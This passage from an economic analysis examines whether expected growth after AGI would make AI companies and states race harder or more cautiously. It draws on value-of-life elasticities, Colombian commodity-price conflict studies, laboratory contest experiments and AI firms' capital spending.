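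But the commitment faces several difficulties. Each person would rather let others pay for the shared good, and Forethought found no reliable voluntary solution. A contract that requires everyone to sign fails if one person refuses, while one that needs only 90% lets people refuse in the hope that enough others will sign. Forethought therefore favours taxation, which no government could impose on two rival states. Coordination also wouldn't increase spending on shared causes if people give them a fixed fraction of their wealth whatever it achieves, as many seem to do now. Finally, one side could bargain for resources by threatening to create something that the other abhors, and fear of such threats would be a new reason to win.

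People who still want ordinary goods can get most of what they want from a modest share, but once they are very rich, they care mainly about aims that no share can satisfy. Forethought notes that a bargain struck now could therefore turn out very differently from one struck later. The competitor in the last table would lose least by accepting the smaller share at around hundredfold growth, when ordinary wants are nearly met, and by far the most after millionfold growth.

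### Whose preferences a company acts on

A company has no utility function of its own, so its choices depend on who controls it and what they stand to lose. Founders often have most of their wealth in one company, while large investors usually spread theirs across many and are therefore far more willing to gamble with any single company.

Suppose a company can take a gamble that will either double its value or make it worthless, and its shareholders all have a γ of 2. A shareholder with 90% of their wealth in the company would accept at most a 5% chance of failure. One with 1% of their wealth in it would accept up to 49.5%, close to the 50% that someone with a γ of zero would accept. A company run for diversified investors can therefore act as if γ were near zero, even though none of its owners has a γ that low.

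Diversification protects investors from one company's bankruptcy but not from human extinction. An investor who held equal stakes in all the leading AI companies would gain little from one of them beating the others, and should want them all to slow down if racing added danger. Whether that affects the companies depends on how much say such investors have, since a founder with a majority of the votes can ignore them.

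Founders may not behave like the cautious shareholder with 90% of their wealth at stake, either. Someone who already has more money than they can spend could be in the race for fame, control or a cause, and more wealth wouldn't reduce those motives. Staff paid in shares benefit if their employer wins, but they also face the physical danger. Skilled researchers can slow a company down by leaving, and they give up less by doing so if they expect to be rich whichever company wins.

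The people in charge may also not bear most of the losses. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can raise its expected value by $100 billion by cutting safety tests, but doing so creates a 5% risk of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion. Because the company can't lose more than it is worth, its own expected loss is only about $50 billion, and everyone else bears the other $450 billion. Cutting the tests therefore looks profitable to the company.

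In a profit calculation, extinction counts as zero, the same as bankruptcy, and the value of being alive doesn't appear. A company that maximised expected profit would therefore act like the earlier competitor whose utility equals consumption. If second place were worth 70% as much as first, the company would accept up to a 30% risk of extinction to come first, whatever growth it expected. Higher interest rates wouldn't make it more careful, because they reduce the value of both places in the same proportion.

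Few directors would knowingly choose a 30% risk of killing everyone, since they would die too. A company could more plausibly take on that much risk through many small decisions, each of which managers judge by its effect on revenue or release dates. Outside investors can insist on more caution while the company needs their money, but a company that earned enough from early AI to pay for its own data centres would answer mainly to its founders.

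## Evidence from safety choices, armed conflict, experiments and AI investment

The answer depends heavily on what the people who run AI companies and governments want and how much danger they will accept to get it, and nobody has measured either. No study has directly tested whether expecting more growth after AGI makes them race harder. The closest evidence comes from what people pay for their own safety, civil wars, contests in laboratory experiments and what AI companies spend.

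### What richer people pay for safety

Economists can test whether wealth makes people more careful, at least with small risks. A year of life is worth v(c) × c in money, where v(c) is its value in years of consumption. If someone whose income doubles will pay twice as much to avoid the same risk of death, v(c) hasn't changed, and they would still accept the same risk for a given percentage rise in consumption. They have become more careful only if they will pay more than twice as much.

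The usual measure is the income elasticity of the value of life, which is the percentage by which that value rises when income rises by 1%. In the utility formula that Jones and Currie use, a year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c) in money. When consumption rises by 1%, the numerator rises by 1/v(c) per cent and the denominator falls by γ per cent, so

elasticity = γ + 1/v(c)

If v(c) is 6, the elasticity is about 0.7 when γ is 0.5, 1.2 when γ is 1 and 2.2 when γ is 2. The elasticity passes 1 when γ is about 0.83, and growth begins to lower the acceptable risk of extinction at the same point. An elasticity at or below 1 is therefore evidence against the wealth effect on safety.

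The next table shows how much the elasticity matters. Its figures are original calculations, which assume that the elasticity stays constant as people get richer and that the loser consumes 70% as much as the winner.

| Income elasticity | v(c) after tenfold growth | Acceptable extinction risk, no growth | Acceptable extinction risk, tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2.1 | 5.3% | 14.3% |
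| 0.8 | 3.8 | 5.6% | 8.7% |
| 1 | 6 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 1.2 | 9.5 | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| 2.2 | 95 | 7.2% | 0.5% |

Many published estimates fall in the upper half of the table. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) combined surveys from many countries that asked people what they would pay for safety. The average income elasticity was between 0.94 and 1.05, or between 0.65 and 0.80 after allowing for other differences between the studies. It was about 1 in poorer countries but only 0.55 in affluent ones. Masterman and Viscusi add that studies of wages in dangerous jobs give similar results. If 0.55 is right for the countries leading in AI, tenfold growth would nearly triple the extinction risk they would accept to win.

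The same two economists had already found, in a study of wages, that the elasticity is higher at lower incomes. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) puts the average value of preventing one death at $107,000 in the poorest group of countries and $6.4 million in the richest. That sixtyfold gap can't be used to test the elasticity, though, because, as Viscusi and Masterman point out, most countries have no reliable estimates of their own, so analysts adjust other countries' figures for income.

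Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, cite other evidence that points to elasticities above 1, from research on long-term economic growth, comparisons between countries and a study of different income groups. US regulators typically assume 0.4 to 0.6. Hammitt and Robinson accept that substantial research supports this range, but think it gives nonsensical results for much poorer populations. At 0.5, for example, someone with a fiftieth of a typical American's consumption would value a year of life at 42 times their annual consumption.

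High elasticities can cause the opposite problem by making a poor person's life worth less than their expected future consumption, which contradicts the theory behind the estimates. With γ at 2, Jones's formula gives this result for anyone who consumes less than two-sevenths as much as a typical American. A γ of 2 therefore fits the poor badly, though it may still describe how people much richer than today's Americans would behave.

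Research on long-term growth is probably the most relevant to a race to AGI, because AGI would make whole societies richer. But other things change as societies get richer. An online essay, *The rising premium of life part 2*, finds weak evidence that middle-income countries today value life more than developed countries did when they had the same income. If something besides income is raising the value of life, estimates from long-term growth will overstate the effect of income. The essay acknowledges that accumulated wealth might also explain the difference.

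Health spending gives more support to the wealth effect. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Robert Hall and Charles Jones argue that standard preferences make health spending rise much faster than income, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra goods do. Jones later reported in *Life and growth* that health spending had taken a rising share of GDP in every OECD country with data for the period he studied. The trend fits their explanation, but new treatments and more generous insurance could also raise spending. Jones attributes part of the American increase to the country's institutions.

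*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) infers how well off people are from growth in the value of life. It estimates that an American's lifetime utility may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas standard formulas suggest that it roughly doubled. If the higher estimate is right, people today have much more to lose than those formulas imply, which would strengthen the case for caution. However, the estimate is very sensitive to the interest rate. If the correct rate is four percentage points above the rate on US Treasury bills, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half.

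Critics also question whether wages reveal the value of life at all. Economists who estimate it from wages assume that the extra pay in dangerous jobs is what workers require to accept the risk. A statistics blog post, *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), cites the economist Peter Dorman's work to argue that there is no evidence that workers demand higher pay for danger. If Dorman is right, elasticities based on wages are weak evidence about preferences. The surveys that Masterman and Viscusi used avoid this problem, but they measure responses to hypothetical payments.

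The evidence from affluent countries weighs against the wealth effect on safety, but it can't establish what happens after very fast growth. In Jones's framework, an elasticity of 0.55 today implies a γ of about 0.4. The elasticity couldn't stay at 0.55 for long, because after about fourteenfold growth, each extra unit of consumption would have to be worth more than the last. The studies also concern small risks to individuals. People who would pay $500 for a safer car may reason differently about a danger to everyone they know, and governments risk people's lives without asking them.

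### Coffee, oil and civil war

Researchers can use civil wars to compare the effects of growth that reaches ordinary people with those of growth that goes to whoever can seize it. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas 2008), a draft of a paper published in 2013, studied about 900 Colombian municipalities between 1988 and 2005. When the world price of coffee or oil changed, it compared violence in municipalities that produced a lot of that commodity with violence elsewhere.

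Growing coffee takes a lot of labour, so a higher coffee price raises rural wages and makes it harder for armed groups to recruit. Oil production employs few people but gives local governments revenue that armed groups can steal. In one case, the mayors of six oil towns gave a paramilitary group control of more than half of their towns' budgets.

The published version of the paper estimates that the 68% fall in coffee prices between 1997 and 2003 increased guerrilla attacks in coffee-growing municipalities by 18%, paramilitary attacks by 31% and war deaths by 14%, relative to other areas. The 2008 draft put these increases at only 4%, 7% and 6%, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Oil prices had the opposite effect. When they rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality rose by an extra 14%, according to the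 published version. Other crops, such as sugar and tobacco, showed the same pattern as coffee, while other natural resources, such as coal and gold, showed the same pattern as oil.

To explain the results, Dube and Vargas use a model by Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó in which each worker chooses between a job and stealing. Workers keep switching until the two pay equally well:

(S / Lₛ) × [rK + w(L − Lₛ)] = (1 − S) × w

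Here Lₛ of the L workers steal, and together they take a share S of everyone else's income, which consists of wages, w, and the return r on capital, K. The left side is what each thief takes, and the right side is the wage an honest worker has left.

If wages and the return on capital both double, the gains from working and from stealing both double, so the number of thieves stays the same. Higher coffee prices reduce violence because they raise wages relative to what there is to steal, and higher oil prices do the reverse. This resembles the contests in which growth matters only if it changes the winner's share.

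Coffee income roughly corresponds to growth that the loser of an AGI race would share, and oil income to growth that only the winner would get. But workers in the model value every peso equally, so the coffee result doesn't depend on diminishing returns. Higher wages keep people out of armed groups because joining means giving up those wages. An AI company wouldn't give up its share of later growth by racing, unless the race caused a catastrophe. In that case, shared growth would encourage restraint much as higher wages do.

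The contrast between coffee and oil holds up fairly well in other countries. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2021) reviews 46 natural experiments on commodity prices and violence. On average, commodity prices had no effect on conflict, because the effects of different commodities cancelled out. The next table gives estimates from a 2020 draft by Blair and colleagues. Each figure is the change in conflict, in standard deviations, when prices rise by one standard deviation.

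| Commodity | Average across the studies | Average allowing for real differences between settings |
|---|---|---|
| Agricultural goods | −0.021 | −0.009 (not significant) |
| Oil | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Minerals mined by hand | +0.004 | +0.004 (marginal) |
| All commodities | −0.001 (not significant) | +0.004 (not significant) |

The second column averages the true effects in the studies reviewed, while the third is a better guide to what would happen elsewhere. The oil result is the same in both. The agriculture result is much weaker in the third column, partly because the prices of some crops don't affect violence the way coffee prices do. Higher banana prices, for instance, increased violence only where bananas grew on large plantations.

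Mining minerals by hand, such as diamonds from riverbeds, employs many workers. But these minerals are also easy to steal, and higher prices for them lead to more violence. AGI might likewise make everyone richer and still cause conflict if one side could seize most of the gains.

The review's one study of the outbreak of full civil wars was an exception, finding little effect of agricultural prices. It measured each country's prices using export shares that changed over time. Political trouble before a war can disrupt exports, so this measure mixes the effects of prices with those of the trouble. *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (Ciccone, 2025) used the same data on 118 countries from 1957 to 2007 but held the shares constant. It found that a typical rise in agricultural prices reduced the risk of a new civil war by about 30%.

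However, that result also depends on the measure. When Ciccone tracked only the price of each country's main agricultural export, the effect over the whole period wasn't statistically significant. Ciccone also cites evidence from 132 countries that higher oil prices escalate conflict where the oil is onshore but reduce it where the oil is offshore. Rebels can tap a pipeline much more easily than an offshore platform, so the risk of conflict may depend less on the size of the prize than on how easily someone can take it. Drexler's argument for secure defences relies on the same idea.

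None of these studies covers wars between states. The people in them were responding to current prices, whereas competitors in an AGI race would be responding to predicted growth. Colombian farmers who joined militias also didn't risk causing human extinction, as AGI developers might. The results are better evidence that sharing matters than that expected wealth makes people cautious.

### Contests in the laboratory

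Experiments can hold the prize constant and change only the players' wealth. In *The effects of conflict budget on the intensity of conflict*, Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019) had students play Tullock's contest in groups of three for 25 rounds. The prize in each round was 180 tokens, worth three pence each. Players who care only about expected money should each bid 40 tokens, however large their budget.

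| Budget per round | Extra payment that players couldn't bid | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | None | 46.4 |
| 180 | None | 69.5 |
| 540 | None | 45.9 |
| 180 | 360, paid once | 46.6 |

Bids rose when the budget doubled from 90 to 180 tokens, then fell when it tripled. With the 180-token budget, three players together spent an average of 209 tokens competing for a prize of 180.

One common explanation for overbidding is that larger budgets give players more room to make expensive mistakes. That could explain why bids rose but not why they fell, so Baik and colleagues suspected that players with large budgets felt rich and cared less about winning. To test this, they gave other players the middle budget and a separate payment they couldn't bid. Those players also bid about 46 tokens. In a review of 39 earlier experiments, two other economists had found a similar rise and fall in overbidding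 as budgets grew relative to the prize.

This experiment is the most direct evidence for a wealth effect on competition, but theory doesn't explain its results well. In Schroyen and Treich's model of people who spend money to win money, richer players usually spend more. Calculations made for this report, assuming logarithmic utility over the money in the experiment, give equilibrium bids of about 25, 32 and 37 tokens for the three budgets. These predicted bids rise steadily, and all three are well below what the students bid. Baik and colleagues give a numerical example in which risk aversion makes bids rise and then fall as budgets grow, but a separate test of the students' willingness to take risks didn't predict their bids.

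The extra payment was also worth only £10.80, which is tiny compared with a student's lifetime earnings. If it changed how much the students wanted to win, they must have been thinking mainly about the money at stake in the experiment. AI executives and officials may also judge gains narrowly, for example by this year's ranking of models. If so, wealth far in the future might affect them less than economists' formulas imply.

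The experiment also kept the prize fixed at 180 tokens. In the review of 39 experiments, overbidding depended on the ratio of the budget to the prize. If both grew tenfold, as they might after AGI, that ratio would stay the same, and if the pattern held, bids would also rise tenfold. The players had no way to destroy the prize for everyone by bidding too aggressively, so the results show how much competitors spend on a race, not how much danger they accept.

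### What AI companies spend

Spending on AI has risen quickly. Capital spending at Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose from $52.5 billion in 2024 to $91.4 billion in 2025, and most of it went to servers, data centres and networks. Meta's capital spending rose from $39 billion to $72 billion over the same period. Early in 2026, Alphabet planned to spend $175–185 billion that year, and Meta $115–135 billion.

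Higher revenue explains only a small part of the increase in capital spending in 2025. Alphabet's revenue grew by about 15% that year, while its capital spending grew by 74%. Meta's capital spending rose from 24% to 36% of its revenue. In the earlier race model with logarithmic utility, a competitor spends the same share of its present budget however large that budget is, so something besides larger budgets must have changed.

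Expectations of AGI rose over the same period, and executives often talk about the prize when they justify their spending. But a larger prize is only one possible reason for the increase. Suppose a company's spending is proportional to the present value of winning, as in Tullock's contest. Any one of these changes would then raise its spending by about 74%:

- The prize becomes 74% larger.
- Investors require a return of 15% a year, and the company comes to expect AGI four years sooner.
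- AGI is ten years away, and the return that investors require falls from 15% to about 9% a year.

Only the first is the stakes argument. The second could happen without any change in people's expected wealth, and the third could happen because investors feel wealthier or because they have become more optimistic about AI. All three may have happened at once, and each company was also reacting to what its rivals spent. Much of the equipment also serves cloud customers, advertising and today's AI products, so some of the investment would have made sense even if nobody expected AGI.

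More detailed figures could help separate these explanations. If companies were spending more because AGI seemed closer, they should favour chips they can use within months over power stations that take years to build. If cheaper funding were the cause, they should also invest more in projects unrelated to AI. Even clear evidence of a larger prize wouldn't show whether expected economic growth was the reason, because a company might expect the same total wealth as before but a larger share for whoever comes first.

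Capital spending is also a poor measure of risk. A company that doubles its computing power can use the extra chips to train a more dangerous model sooner or to test its existing model for longer, and the purchase looks the same in its accounts either way.
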